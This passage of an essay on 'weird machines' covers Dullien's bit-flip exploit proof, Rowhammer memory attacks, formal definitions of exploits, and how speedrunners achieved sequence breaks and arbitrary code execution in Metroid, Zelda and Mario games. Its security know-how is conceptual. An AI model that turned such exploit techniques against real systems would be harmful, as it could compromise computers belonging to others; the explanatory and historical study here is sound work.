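Its security property is defined as a game. An attacker writes a program that can exchange any number of messages with the machine. At some point a defender stores a randomly chosen secret under a randomly chosen password, and the attacker's program then continues. The property holds if the attacker has no better chance of getting the secret than by guessing passwords, which is at most 1 in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) per message sent.

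Dullien then makes the attacker much stronger. After the defender's secret is in the machine, the attacker may, a single time, stop the program at any point, flip one bit of their choice and let it continue. The bit can be anywhere in memory except the first seven cells, which stand for the registers where the processor keeps the numbers it is working on. The program is in separate memory that the attacker can't change. Real attackers seldom have so much control over where and when memory errors occur. Dullien chose this model because a program that withstands such a strong attacker also withstands weaker ones.

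He wrote two versions of the machine. One keeps the pairs in a *linked list*, a common structure in which each record holds the address of the next. Each record here takes up three cells, for the password, the secret and that address. The attacker stores and withdraws a few pairs in an order chosen to place one of the attacker's records just before the defender's, and to make another of the attacker's records link to the first. That link holds the number 6, the address where the first record begins. Flipping the last bit changes the 6 to a 7, so the program starts reading the record one cell too late.

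| Cell | What it holds | What the program takes it for after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Not part of the record |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Password |
| 8 | Link | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Link |
| 10 | Defender's secret | Not part of the record |

The attacker now sends the number in cell 7 as a password. The program finds a match, prints the contents of cell 8 and deletes the record. Whenever it deletes a record, it writes the address of the next free record into the link cell. That address is 12, and the program treats cell 9 as the link cell, so the defender's password is now 12. The attacker sends 12 and receives the secret.

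Throughout the attack, the computer runs only the original program, in an order the program allows. Dullien stresses this because many defences aim to stop attackers from diverting a program to instructions of their choice. Those defences would not have prevented this attack, because it doesn't divert the program.

The other version stores the pairs one after another in a plain array and searches from the beginning each time. With one flipped bit, an attacker can alter a password or a secret, but neither change helps. If they know the password, they could have withdrawn the pair and stored an altered one without any flip. If they don't know it, they won't know the altered one either. They can also put a stray number into an empty pair, which creates a weird state. The program then either overwrites the pair as if it were empty or, when someone sends the stray number as a password, prints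 a 0 and clears the pair. A flip can also make two passwords identical, but Dullien shows that this produces nothing an ordinary user couldn't obtain.

The proof generalises from these cases. An attacker without the flip can achieve anything an attacker with it can by sending at most 10,000 extra messages, most of which fill the array with dummy pairs and empty it again to reach a particular place. The flip therefore helps an attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, and those have about one chance in 430,000 of succeeding. The proof assumes that the array version is secure when nobody tampers with memory. Dullien leaves readers to check the list of reachable states against the 45 lines of code.

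The two versions simulate the same intended machine. The array version is slower, since it may have to search 5,000 entries for each message, but no cell in the array contains the address of another. Dullien suspects that such addresses account for the difference between the versions, and that a single linked list that an attacker can reach may be enough for almost anything to happen.

The gap between intended rules and implemented mechanics is therefore not always useful to an attacker. The array version still has weird states, but an attacker can't exploit them. Premise 2 remains true of it because only its mechanics confine the attacker, but they do so about as well as the intended rules would. Dullien thinks unexploitable programs are the exception when attackers have enough time to prepare, and he lists several bugs that experts had dismissed as harmless before someone exploited them.

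### Rowhammer

The proof assumes that the attacker is given one flipped bit, but attackers can also flip bits themselves. The main memory of most computers, called DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, with the capacitors arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip restores it many times a second. To read anything, the computer has to open the whole row that holds it, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program makes the computer open the same rows often enough, some nearby capacitors lose so much charge before the chip restores it that their bits flip.

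This is *Rowhammer*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel described in 2014. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises their work. The 2014 team tested 129 memory modules and found the fault in 110, including every one made in 2012 or 2013. On ordinary computers, a few lines of code that read two addresses in turn flipped thousands of bits. A version that read only one address flipped none, because the computer then keeps the row open instead of reopening it.

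The programs that caused the flips did not write to memory, and they had no permission to access the memory that changed. An operating system separates programs by controlling which addresses each may use. Rowhammer gets around this because the rows are physically next to each other. In 2015 Dullien and Mark Seaborn used the effect to let an ordinary program take control of the whole computer.

Manufacturers have been adding defences ever since, and researchers have continued to defeat them. *Retrospective* (2023), which looks back at the original work, describes changes to both memory chips and their controllers. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) studied the defences built into DDR5, a recent type of memory, and found considerably fewer blind spots than in the previous type, DDR4, but their attack still worked on SK Hynix chips. The team announced the attack in September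 2025 and said that the chips' built-in error correction did not stop Rowhammer either, according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025). In 2026, two other teams used Rowhammer on the memory of Nvidia graphics cards and from there took over the host computer. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that this works only if a certain memory protection is off, as it is by default.

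The underlying fault has worsened as manufacturers have made the capacitors smaller. *HARE* (Bostancı, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of openings needed for a first flip fell by more than a factor of ten in less than a decade. Many defences need to know that number to restore the neighbouring rows in time, but repeated measurements on DDR4 modules from three manufacturers showed that it changes unpredictably. In 99.9% of simulated trials, a defence based on a single measurement let through an error that the chip couldn't correct, after 8.5 minutes on average. With continual remeasurement, this happened in 6.2% of trials.

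This does not refute Dullien's proof, which covers only a single bit flip outside the registers and the program. Rowhammer can flip several bits, and it can change a program's instructions, because an ordinary computer keeps them in the same memory as its data. A proof about software depends on assumptions about how the hardware works. Hardware engineers also have an intended machine, in which reading one row of memory leaves the others unchanged, and the chips they build simulate it imperfectly.

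### Weird compared with what?

Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, point out a gap in Dullien's definition. If a computer jumps from one sane state to another when the intended machine has no such transition, it never enters a weird state, so the jump doesn't count as an exploit under his definition. If the lock's designer had used two bits, with 00 for locked, 01 for card accepted and 10 for open, one flipped bit could have taken it from locked to open. Both states are sane, but the door would have opened without anyone showing a card.

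Many sequence breaks have this form. A hero who gets past a locked door may be in a room the game's designers built, with items they allowed, so that only the way in was unplanned. The same thing happens in TLS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. The two sides of a connection have to exchange messages in a set order to establish who they are. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) describes earlier research in which servers accepted messages in an order the protocol's designers never intended, which let a client skip the step where it proves its identity. Each message was legitimate, and no memory was corrupted.

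Paykin and colleagues therefore define exploits by behaviour. Programmers write in a language such as C, and a compiler translates their code into instructions for the processor. An attack counts as an exploit if it makes the translated program do something that the original could never do under the rules of its language. In one of their examples, a program asks for a user number and looks up that user's record. The original accepts only a number, but the translation pastes whatever the user types into a database query, so someone who types "0 OR true" receives every user's record.

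This definition has the advantage of comparing the running program with an existing text, whereas Dullien compares it with an idea in the programmer's head. But the text itself may contain the mistake. If a programmer writes a faulty test for walls and the compiler translates it correctly, a hero who passes through a wall is doing what the original program allows, so the definition doesn't count this as an exploit. The definition also includes some cases that few people would call attacks, such as a program running out of memory when the rules of its language assume that memory is unlimited.

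Both definitions compare the computer with a standard, so changing the standard changes which states are weird. Suppose the owner of the three-bit lock wants to let in, just once, a visitor who has the code but no card. The pattern 110 allows this, because the code opens the door and the lock returns to normal when the door shuts. If the owner adopts 110 and 101 as the states for such a visit, these two weird states become sane without any change to the lock.

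If no designer or owner had said what the device was for, it would still have eight states and a rule for moving between them, but no state would be weirder than another. A river also has states, and physical law determines how each leads to the next. A flood that cuts a new channel may surprise people downstream, but the river hasn't departed from a plan. Dullien's categories don't apply to a system that nobody specified. The physical world as a whole may be such a system, though the locks and memory chips that people have built in it are not.

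## Sequence breaks and code execution in console games

Unlike a river, a console game has makers with a plan, so we can ask how far a run departs from it. Some runs use only movements that the makers put into the game, but in an order they did not foresee. In others, the player changes a stored number so that an exit leads to the wrong place. In the most extreme runs, the console stops running the game and runs a program that the player has entered with the controller. Speedrunners document their tricks in detail so that others can repeat them, and the best accounts trace what the processor does instruction by instruction.

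### Early boots in *Metroid Prime*

The term "sequence break" spread from players of *Metroid Prime* (2002), in which the bounty hunter Samus explores a planet and collects equipment that lets her reach new areas. Metroid 2002's fan guide *An Introduction to Sequence Breaking* recommends a trick for beginners that gets the Space Jump Boots, which let Samus jump again in mid-air, as soon as she lands on the planet. The boots are in an alcove beyond a ledge that she can't reach with an ordinary jump from her ship.

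The trick combines features that the makers included on purpose. A player can lock Samus's view onto a target, and jumping sideways then makes her circle the target, which helps her dodge its fire. According to VGFacts, the jump gives her sideways speed and the lock pulls her path into a curve. If the player releases the lock just as the jump starts, she keeps the speed without the pull, so she flies further than in a normal jump. To reach the ledge, the player stands on the back corner of the ship, locks onto a distant plant, jumps to the right and releases the lock a split second later.

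The program moves Samus by its usual rules and gives the boots to anyone who reaches the alcove, so nothing malfunctions. The developers had relied on distance to keep players away until later. With the boots, a player can also reach a set of missiles without fighting the boss that normally comes first, then jump over the pit where another enemy guards the next item.

In later versions of the game, the player has to lock onto a creature in a nearby room and walk backwards to the ship without losing the lock. In the *Interview with LeRoy Strauss*, an interviewer from the fan site Samus.co.uk suggests to Strauss, who had worked on the game, that most of the changes in those versions seemed designed to block known skips. Strauss replies that he doesn't know for sure, and that he was flattered that people had played the game in such depth.

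The makers of *Metroid Dread* (2021) planned for players who get items early. Anyone who has the bombs before fighting the boss Kraid can destroy a block in his room that only a bomb can break, revealing a hidden launcher that helps in the fight (Blizzard Watch, 2021). Strictly, this isn't a sequence break because the makers allowed for it, but players call it one too, and nobody could tell the two cases apart from the button presses alone.

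### A wrong warp in *Ocarina of Time*

The next shortcut, a warp in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, depends on stored numbers. According to Read-Only Memory's *A Brief History of Speedrunning*, the fastest completion times for the game fell from just under five hours in 2006 to under one hour in September 2011. By then, players thought they had found the perfect route and expected only small gains from smoother play. A few months later, ChristianF23 found a warp that skipped several cutscenes (scripted scenes the player doesn't control). Two other players, Sockfolder and robdog, worked out and tested a list of places it could lead. One warp took the hero, Link, from the boss of the first dungeon to the last sequence of the final battle. In theory, a run could now take 22 minutes, and by March 2017 the record was 17:09.

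ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Wrong Warp Explained* shows how this works. The game has a table of 1,556 numbered records, each specifying a scene and a position in it. Each entrance has at least four consecutive records, one for each combination of child or adult Link and day or night. Records for any cutscenes at that entrance come next. To load a cutscene, the program takes the number of the entrance's first record, adds 4 to skip the ordinary records, and adds the cutscene's number.

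After Link beats the first boss, a beam of blue light normally carries him to the forest outside. The program stores 238 as the next entrance and 1 as the cutscene, so it loads record 238 + 4 + 1 = 243, which is for that spot in the forest. The player can't move Link during this time, but a glitch involving an unexpected use of a bottle makes it possible. If Link then goes back through the door into the dungeon at exactly the right moment, the door's number, 594, replaces 238. The cutscene number is still 1, so the program loads record 594 + 4 + 1 = 599, which is for the collapsing tower at the end of the game.

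The program mistakenly adds the two numbers without checking that they came from the same event. The number stored by the door is correct for a door, and the addition itself is correct.

Link may still not arrive safely. The tower scene doesn't set up its own cutscene, so the program tries to play whatever is in memory where the last one was. That data can do nothing, run forever or crash the game. The game also tracks things such as switches in the same few memory cells in every scene, and leaving through the door doesn't clear them. If the player has knocked down a certain ladder in the first dungeon, one of the tower's gates is already open when Link gets there.

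MediaCommons' *The Life and Death of Ocarina of Time Speedrunning* calls the discovery amazing but regrettable, because it skipped 12 years of earlier finds and left a run that was "twenty percent collecting chickens". The essay also points out that developers of most competitive games quickly weaken any strategy that becomes too strong, but speedrunners rely on developers who have stopped paying attention.

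### How *Super Mario World* reaches the credits in 41.68 seconds

A wrong warp can lead only to places that are already in the game. Arbitrary code execution removes that limit, and the jump to the credits in *Super Mario World* is one of the best-documented examples. *Submission #6432* (Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun, 2019) describes a tool-assisted run that makes this jump in 41.68 seconds. The run is 2,505 frames long, at about 60 frames per second, and its makers re-recorded part of it 23,139 times.

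Mario can ride Yoshi, a dinosaur that swallows things it catches with its tongue. If Yoshi swallows a power-up, such as a mushroom, Mario should get the benefit, so the game's data mark which objects count as power-ups. Masterjun (2014) found in *Submission #4315* that this mark is also on the Charging Chuck, an enemy dressed as an American football player. The mistake makes no difference in ordinary play, because Yoshi isn't meant to eat Chucks and another mark makes his tongue pass through them.

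Players get around this with a coin. The game keeps objects in numbered slots, and for Yoshi's tongue it stores only the slot number of the caught object. If Mario collects a coin at the same moment as Yoshi licks it, the coin disappears and its slot is empty, but the game still stores that slot number for the tongue. If a Chuck then appears in the same slot, the game places it on the tongue, and Yoshi swallows it.

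Each cell of a computer's memory has a numbered address. The processor carries out instructions in order of address unless one makes it jump elsewhere. To give Mario the effect of a power-up, the program looks up the address where the instructions for that effect begin, and the processor jumps there. The developers wrote no instructions for eating a Chuck, so the lookup produces a meaningless address with no memory connected to it, and the processor jumps there anyway.

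**Open bus.** Contributors to TASVideos, the site that published the run, explained what happens next. The processor uses 24 wires to choose an address and eight more, called the *data bus*, to receive the number stored there, from 0 to 255. Normally, a chip responds to the address by setting the data bus. If no chip responds, the wires briefly keep the charge from the last transfer, and the processor reads the previous number again. Engineers call a range of addresses where no chip responds *open bus*.

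Some players suspected a hardware fault and wanted to see the trick on a real console before they voted on the run. One contributor replied that the bad jump was a bug in the game, and that the leftover numbers were the same every time, though they would look nearly random to a programmer who didn't know the processor well. After the jump, the console is in what Dullien calls a weird state, and its next actions depend on electrical behaviour that no game designer had any reason to consider.

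The processor treats the number left on the wires as an instruction and carries it out. The first such number is 1, the start of the address that the processor jumped to. Carrying out an instruction usually involves reading another number, which stays on the wires and becomes the next instruction.

The makers of the run want the processor to reach the eight addresses where the console keeps the raw state of its controllers. These are about 2,000 addresses behind the starting point, and the processor moves only forwards unless it jumps. The addresses just before them belong to other parts of the console, and many of the numbers there would send the processor back to the start. The player can influence the route in only a few ways, such as by choosing where Mario and Yoshi stand and which buttons to press just beforehand.

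| Number on the wires | What the processor does | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a cell whose address depends on Yoshi's position | 23 |
| 23 | Reads a cell whose address depends on the buttons | 6 |
| 6 | Doubles the number in cell 6 but keeps only eight bits, so 255 becomes 254 | 254 |
| 254 | Adds 1 to a cell that holds 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Runs a short routine elsewhere and returns | 1 |
| 1, 23, 6 | Repeats the first three steps, and 254 becomes 252 | 252 |
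| 252 | Jumps to an address well before the controller data | 38 |
| 38 | Shifts the bits of a number that depends on Mario's position | 77 |
| 77 | Repeats a harmless calculation until a timed signal interrupts it | 1 |
| 1, 23, 6 | Repeats the first three steps again, and 252 becomes 248 | 248 |
| 248 | Switches to decimal arithmetic, over and over, while moving forwards | 251 |
| 251 | Switches to a mode that imitates an older processor | Various |

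In this older mode, the dangerous numbers no longer send the processor back, so it runs a few hundred more meaningless instructions and reaches the controller data.

Doomsday31415 and colleagues call this whole passage "The Miracle". They call the jump at 252 the first piece of magic, and use "miracle" again for the appearance of 251. In 2026 a player called oddboo explained the 251 in TASVideos' *User Files for Super Mario World*. At one address on the way, the console controls only two of the eight wires and sets both to 1. The other six keep their charge, so 248, which is 11111000 in binary, becomes 11111011, or 251. This coincidence between unrelated details of the console happens every time a player gives the same inputs.

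With the same reasoning, oddboo found at least 20 other addresses that the processor could reach. One demonstration ran unplanned code after 2,412 frames and made Mario swim in a level without water, but it didn't reach the credits. An earlier run by oddboo reached them through a different glitch, but it took 44 frames longer than the 2019 record, and oddboo posted it with a request for help. Another route was possible in theory but too cumbersome to use.

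The processor runs the button presses as a program. The console reads 16 bits from each controller, one for each button and four spare, and stores them as two numbers, so four controllers provide eight numbers per frame. Holding up and left on the first controller, for example, produces 10, which this processor treats as an instruction to double a number. The credits program needs more than eight numbers, so part of it makes the processor wait for the next frame and then go back to the first controller's numbers, which new button presses have replaced.

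The program takes three frames, compared with five for Masterjun's 2014 version. It puts the processor back in its normal mode, uses some of the game's instructions to select the credits and restarts the game's main loop. The screen then fades and the credits begin. To save space, the program uses one number as both the end of one instruction and the beginning of another. Its makers also wrote two-frame programs that worked on an emulator, but all of these failed on a real console.

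The record has improved slowly, by 0.3 seconds over five years. Masterjun's run in May 2014 took 2,523 frames. *Submission #4797* (BrunoVisnadi, Amaraticando and Masterjun, 2015) cut this to 2,513, and the 2019 run saved another eight. One part of the 2019 run uses a group of fireballs arranged so that one would hit a shell on the earliest possible frame, because the game checks each fireball for collisions only every fourth frame.

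The run needs some of the four spare bits, which ordinary controllers have no buttons for. In a TASVideos discussion of an earlier run, one player objected that a tool-assisted run is worthless if nobody could reproduce it on real hardware. Others replied that Nintendo's own mouse for the console sends even more bits, and he said he would accept the run if an official device could produce the inputs. TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario World* lists the 2019 run as verified on a console.

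### Other programs inside the game

A player can start more than the credits this way. In January 2014, Masterjun's *Submission #4156* presented a run that turns *Super Mario World* into two other games, *Pong* and *Snake*. The judge who accepted it for TASVideos gave it its own category because it neither reached the ending nor aimed for speed.

This run reached the controller data by an older, more laborious route that Masterjun had developed for an earlier credits run. The player makes the game create an object that isn't part of the game, and the processor then jumps into the list of objects on the screen. The list stores each object's horizontal position, vertical position and picture as numbers. A switch 76 across and 24 down, with picture number 66, is stored as 76, 24, 66, which the processor treats as an instruction to jump to the controller data. To get the switch into the right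 slot, the player has to create five Yoshis and then get rid of four.

Masterjun's team showed the run at the charity event Awesome Games Done Quick, on a real console connected to a device that plays back prepared inputs. According to TASBot's *AGDQ 2014*, the device imitated eight controllers and sent 48 numbers per frame. The team had finished testing only 22 hours earlier. They let people play *Pong* and *Snake*, which showed that these were working games rather than recordings.

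At the same event a year later, a team took over a console from a game that was not running on its main processor. *Pokémon Plays Twitch* (Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter) describes how they played *Pokémon Red*, a Game Boy game, through an adapter plugged into a Super Nintendo. They reset the console while the game was saving, which left a damaged file with 255 Pokémon instead of the usual few. Rearranging the Pokémon moved blocks of memory, and throwing away items lowered stored numbers one at a time. Since the same numbers can stand for items or instructions, the team could write a short program this way. They then used the adapter's documented commands to reach the Super Nintendo's memory and install a program that displayed live messages from people watching online.

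All these runs were prepared in advance, but players soon learned to do the credits jump by hand. Jeffw356 did it first, on an emulator, according to The A.V. Club's *A speedrunner tricked Super Mario World into ending in 6 minutes*. In January 2015 SethBling became the first to do it on an actual console. His first run took 5:59, according to Kotaku, and a day later he managed 4:49. In 2022 FURiOUS did it in 41.022 seconds, according to Guinness World Records' *Super Mario World 0 exit completed in 41.022 seconds to break record*. His time isn't directly comparable with that of the tool-assisted run, which is timed from when the console is switched on.

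SethBling later wrote a version of *Flappy Bird* into the game by hand on an original console. Cowan reported in Digital Trends that no other player had yet done this.

In each of these cases, switching off the console erased the new program. But Cooper Harasyn discovered a way to corrupt a save file, and in 2017 SethBling used it to store a *hex editor*, a tool for viewing and changing the numbers in memory, in an unused part of the cartridge's save memory, as Motherboard reported. Save memory keeps its contents when the console is off, so the editor remained. Hackaday's *Super Mario World Jailbreak Requires No External Hardware* (2017) reports that the job took an unmodified console and cartridge, three controllers, two adapters for connecting them, clamps to hold down buttons, and about an hour of delicate play.

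An easier method now exists for Nintendo's own emulator, which runs the game on newer consoles. A group of specialists took years to find these tricks, but following the instructions takes mainly patience. SethBling and Mally, in their guide *Installing SMW Hex Editor on Canoe*, describe the method as low-skill. It requires only one controller, and players can pause to read the next step and use save states to undo mistakes.

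AI systems have also started to help. *Submission #10588* (IgorOliveira66X, 2026) presents a run of 2 hours and 42 minutes that rewrites the game's music, graphics and text while Mario is playing through it. The run took three months to make. IgorOliveira66X did not understand some of the basic ideas of code execution when he started, and he credits ChatGPT with helping him do things he hadn't known were possible.

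### How many games have such flaws?

A *Super Mario World* player can run any program that the console can run and that fits in its memory, so the game's action space is far larger than its makers intended. The remaining limits come from the hardware. Cecil and colleagues, for instance, tried to show crude video on the Super Nintendo before settling on a chat program. They gave up on video because they couldn't send data fast enough and the processor was too slow. The *Pokémon* run did reach a second machine, but through an adapter built to pass commands between the two.

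These cases do not show how often a determined player would find something similar in another game. In a thread on TASVideos, players listed 28 games in which they believed code execution was possible, and named about ten more without published runs. Some of these claims were doubtful. In *Super Mario Land 2*, for example, players can run only certain instructions, so several contributors argued that the execution isn't arbitrary. Others had hoped that a fault in how some Nintendo Entertainment System games read the controller would make code execution possible in many of them. A contributor who knew of several tests said that fewer games were vulnerable than people had imagined, and another said that a crash was more likely.

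Nobody can turn such a list into a rate, because it doesn't include the games that people searched without success. It also favours famous games, such as the *Mario*, *Zelda* and *Pokémon* series, which have had the most people looking for glitches. An obscure game may be missing because it is robust or because nobody has searched it.

People have raced through *Doom* (1993) since its first year, yet Read-Only Memory's history describes it as largely glitchless, with no way to skip levels and hardly any ways through walls. Jazz Mickle, who makes levels for it, could name only one severe glitch, which lets the hero run faster diagonally. A long search by many skilled players can therefore turn up few glitches, though players rarely write up what they failed to find.

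One exception in the TASVideos thread is *Battletoads*, a 1991 action game. A site administrator wrote that it also runs instructions from open bus for a short time. In theory, a player could control the game from there, but the administrator said this was very hard and "no one feels like doing it".

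## What it took to find code execution in Super Mario Bros.

Someone did find a way to execute code in *Super Mario Bros.* (1985), although the people who knew the game best thought it was impossible. Few programs have had more people searching them for flaws. TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario Bros* lists separate records for finishing the game with the fewest presses of the A button, with the most coins and without running. The ordinary tool-assisted record for the original cartridge, 4:57.31, has stood since January 2011. Players could already run their own code in *Super Mario World* and *Super Mario Bros. 3*, but in the original they had done so only by changing cartridges partway through.

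The first run to achieve arbitrary code execution (ACE) in Super Mario Bros. without swapping cartridges appeared in spring 2026. On TASVideos, one forum member responded by listing "SMB1 is too well studied to have ACE hiding in it" among the falsehoods speedrunners believe. The run's makers wrote a long account of the search, which describes their failures in as much detail as their success.

### An accident in the sequel

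The search began with a crash in the game's Japanese sequel, known elsewhere as *The Lost Levels*. On 13 March 2025, a player called LuigiSidekick posted clips of a casual game on Twitter, including one in which the game crashed in the final level and returned the player to the Switch's menu. According to GamesRadar+, nothing more came of it until speedrunners noticed the clip. *Submission #10211* (HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues, 2026) credits a player called Simplistic6502 with confirming that the crash might allow code execution. On 1 April, *Submission #9613* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025) presented a run that used it to reach the sequel's ending in 7:44.818.

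The crash comes from how the game keeps track of enemies. It has five enemy slots, and a large enemy, such as the villain Bowser or a long rotating bar of fire, takes up two. If a large enemy appears when only one slot is free, the program looks for a second slot beyond the end of the list. It treats the first cell that contains 0 as free and writes a number from 128 to 132 there. In the sequel, the first such mistake fills an unused cell and does no harm. The second overwrites the type number of a green Koopa, a kind of turtle, because that number is 0. The game has no enemy with the new number, so when the program looks up how this one behaves, the processor jumps to an address right next to the controller data.

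### Dead ends

The original game contains the same bug, and threecreepio, who had worked on the sequel, was "confident that it was of course not possible" to use it for code execution but decided this was a good time to check.

The version for the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese add-on that played games from floppy disks, offered the best chance of code execution. It can keep running after certain signals to the processor that would crash the cartridge version. It also has a different Minus World, a stray level labelled "-1" that players reach through a glitch. As TASVideos explains, the cartridge's Minus World repeats forever, but players can complete the one on the disk and go on to two more levels, the last of which ends the game. The program loads this level's enemies from a part of memory that contains some of its own code, so the level has many enemies that nobody placed there, including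 many Bowsers and Koopas.

threecreepio modified a copy of the game to make the level data easier to search, and expected the rest to be easy. From the end of March to October 2025, threecreepio tried every combination of enemies that the game would produce, gave up repeatedly and came back. Minus World is underwater, where players can't stomp on enemies and enemies don't turn round when they collide. The later Bowsers were too far away to reach in time, and the Koopas never appeared when the bug needed them.

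At the end of the year, threecreepio asked other specialists for help. On Christmas Day, threecreepio, Lain, Simplistic6502 and Kosmic, a leading *Super Mario Bros.* speedrunner, set up a group chat. At first they mostly found more reasons why the idea would fail. For a while Simplistic6502 was convinced there was no hope, and Kosmic was preparing a video about how close the game came to allowing code execution.

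One day threecreepio and Kosmic were reviewing the obstacles again. The level contained a single Goomba, a small enemy that only walked left. If it could walk right, it would fill the last slot they needed. threecreepio remembered that Goombas turn into Buzzy Beetles once the player has finished the game. A Buzzy Beetle turns to face the player when it lands, and this one would start high above the ground. A player who stood on the right side of the screen could make it walk right, to Bowser.

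The designers had included this change of enemies on purpose, as part of a harder second round, and anyone who had finished the game could have seen it. Connecting the change with the bug had taken nine months.

### Three copies of one number

With the beetle in place, the player can trigger the bug twice. The first Bowser fills some unused cells. The second overwrites the next cell that contains 0, which records what the player's character is doing. That cell normally contains a number from 0 to 3, with 0 for standing on the ground, and the program uses it to choose one of four routines from a list. The program ignores the part of the number that stands for 128, so 128 to 131 choose the same four routines. But 132 chooses a fifth, which doesn't exist, so the processor reads whatever follows the list as an address and jumps there.

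That address belongs to the graphics chip's *registers*, cells through which the processor and the chip exchange data. They don't contain a program, and what the processor reads there depends on what the chip is drawing at that instant. threecreepio doubted anyone could use them and wasn't sure any emulator reproduced them accurately enough to test it.

OnehundredthCoin, who could use them, joined by chance. He was watching Kosmic's live stream when Kosmic said that code execution in the game was extremely close but not possible, and he messaged him to ask for details. He had recently written a set of tests for emulator developers. One of the latest covered exactly what the processor receives when it reads a particular register at each moment as a line is drawn.

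The processor was about to take its next instruction from that same register. OnehundredthCoin worked out that about half the time, the processor would receive the vertical position of the last sprite (a small movable picture) in the chip's list. This sprite belonged to a Blooper, a squid whose height the player can control. The processor can't read the next two registers, so it receives the number left over from the last transfer, much as it does on open bus in *Super Mario World*. So the player could make the processor carry out one instruction, as long as it consisted of the same number three times.

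Since there are only 256 possible numbers, OnehundredthCoin tried them all and found about 20 that changed something in a useful part of memory. On a disk system, that part includes the game's own program, because the console copies it from the disk into ordinary memory without write protection. threecreepio compared each change with a *disassembly*, a human-readable version of the game's machine code, and found that nearly all were useless. One change broke the routine that scrolls the screen and sent the processor to within 20 cells of the controller data, but the processor always went back or crashed before reaching it.

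Simplistic6502 then pointed out that they could play as Luigi. The instruction adds the player's number, 0 for Mario and 1 for Luigi, to an address, so playing as Luigi would make some of the changes affect the neighbouring cell instead. This produced a few new options, one of which worked.

It needs the Blooper's position to be 156. As an instruction, 156 makes the processor store a number at an address given by the next two numbers, which are also 156. With Luigi's 1 added, this address is 156 × 256 + 156 + 1 = 40,093. To get the number it stores there, the processor compares 10 and 157 in binary (00001010 and 10011101) and keeps only the digits that are 1 in both, which gives 00001000, or 8.

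Cell 40,093, in the routine that controls power-ups, contained the start of an instruction that checks which power-up has appeared. With an 8 there, the processor instead adds a number to the *stack*, where it keeps the addresses it has to return to. The next time it returns from a routine, it reads the extra number as part of the address and goes to the wrong place, 22 cells before the controller data. This time, the team could get the processor through those cells. Within 15 minutes of trying the change, threecreepio had code execution that was easy to control.

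The finished run first completes Minus World, which counts as beating the game and unlocks the harder round. It then returns to Minus World as Luigi, triggers the bug and resets the console. The changed byte survives the reset and lets the player choose which world to start in. The run uses world 3 because the number that represents the mountains behind level 1-1 would freeze the processor if run as an instruction. Playing as Mario again, the player hits a block, a mushroom rises out of it, and the processor starts to run the controller inputs as instructions.

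Reaching the ending takes 12 more frames, with one instruction in each. Part of this program moves the player to world 8. The game counts worlds from 0, so world 8 is stored as 7, and the program turns a 2 into a 7 by adding 1, doubling, and adding 1 again. HappyLee, who made the ordinary record run of 2011, saved two frames by placing Mario and a kicked shell where their positions already supplied some of the numbers.

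### What the search needed

A year passed between threecreepio's first attempt and the published run. This was not a year of full-time work, but it occupied several people who already knew the game very well. Five share the credit for the run. They also had much that someone meeting a strange machine for the first time would lack:

- the disassembly, which let them predict what a changed byte would do before they tried it
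- emulators with save states
- threecreepio's modified copy of the game for searching the level data
- the bug itself, which several of them had already exploited in the sequel
- OnehundredthCoin's knowledge of the graphics chip

Besides save states, OnehundredthCoin needed to know which register mattered and what it returned before he could search mechanically through all 256 numbers. He usually saved the machine's state just before the strange instruction and restarted from there with each possible number. His own emulator couldn't run disk games, so he copied the contents of memory into it from another one. He lost almost nothing when an attempt failed, which is seldom true of experiments on things outside a computer.

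The team also had luck. In the original game, two unused cells block the overwriting, one more than the team could handle, but Bowser happens to fill both at once. The Blooper was in the right place in the chip's list, and Luigi's number moved the change to a useful cell. But the team was looking for any route, so it was much more likely that some set of coincidences would help them than that this particular one would occur.

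At least three experts had been too pessimistic, but the obstacles they listed were real, and the final route avoided them. Although the whole program takes up only 32 kilobytes, the game fits Arbital's definition of a rich domain, where the known mechanics don't let people easily prove that a goal is out of reach. Such pessimism may still be right more often than not, since people rarely write up failed searches.

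### Consoles where it works

The method doesn't work on the cartridge version, which most people outside Japan played, because the processor can't overwrite the program on a cartridge. Even on a disk system it often fails, because the numbers left on the wires depend on how the console started as well as on the player's inputs, whereas in *Super Mario World* the same inputs always leave the same numbers.

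The processor and the graphics chip share a master clock. A processor cycle lasts 12 ticks and a graphics cycle lasts four, so the two can line up in four ways. The alignment is essentially random each time someone switches the console on, and in one of the four, the processor reads something other than the Blooper's height. Other details of timing also vary, in ways that differ between consoles. The method can't work on many older consoles because their graphics chips don't let the processor read that register.

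Kosmic tested the run on his own console, which behaved differently from all of OnehundredthCoin's. When an attempt failed, the team couldn't easily tell whether they had been unlucky, the emulator was inaccurate, or a modification to Kosmic's console was interfering. They had succeeded at least three times on original hardware by the time they published.

HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* gives the shortest code-execution route as 5 minutes and 15 seconds, about 30 seconds slower than the world record for an ordinary speedrun. In Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026), Kosmic says the discovery was mainly about "making it possible and solving it". *Mario's Next ACE*, a newsletter that appeared on speedrun.com after the discovery in the sequel, reports that some speedrunners call code execution the Holy Grail, while others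 would rather keep it off the leaderboards because it can make a favourite game barely recognisable.

One voter on TASVideos admired the work but voted "meh". He argued that it was not the fastest way to finish the game, and that it was the first code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* only if runs that swap cartridges were excluded, which he thought was arbitrary. HappyLee answered that tool-assisted runs and speedruns normally ban cartridge swaps. The judge accepted the run into the site's Alternative class.

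### Cartridges as inputs

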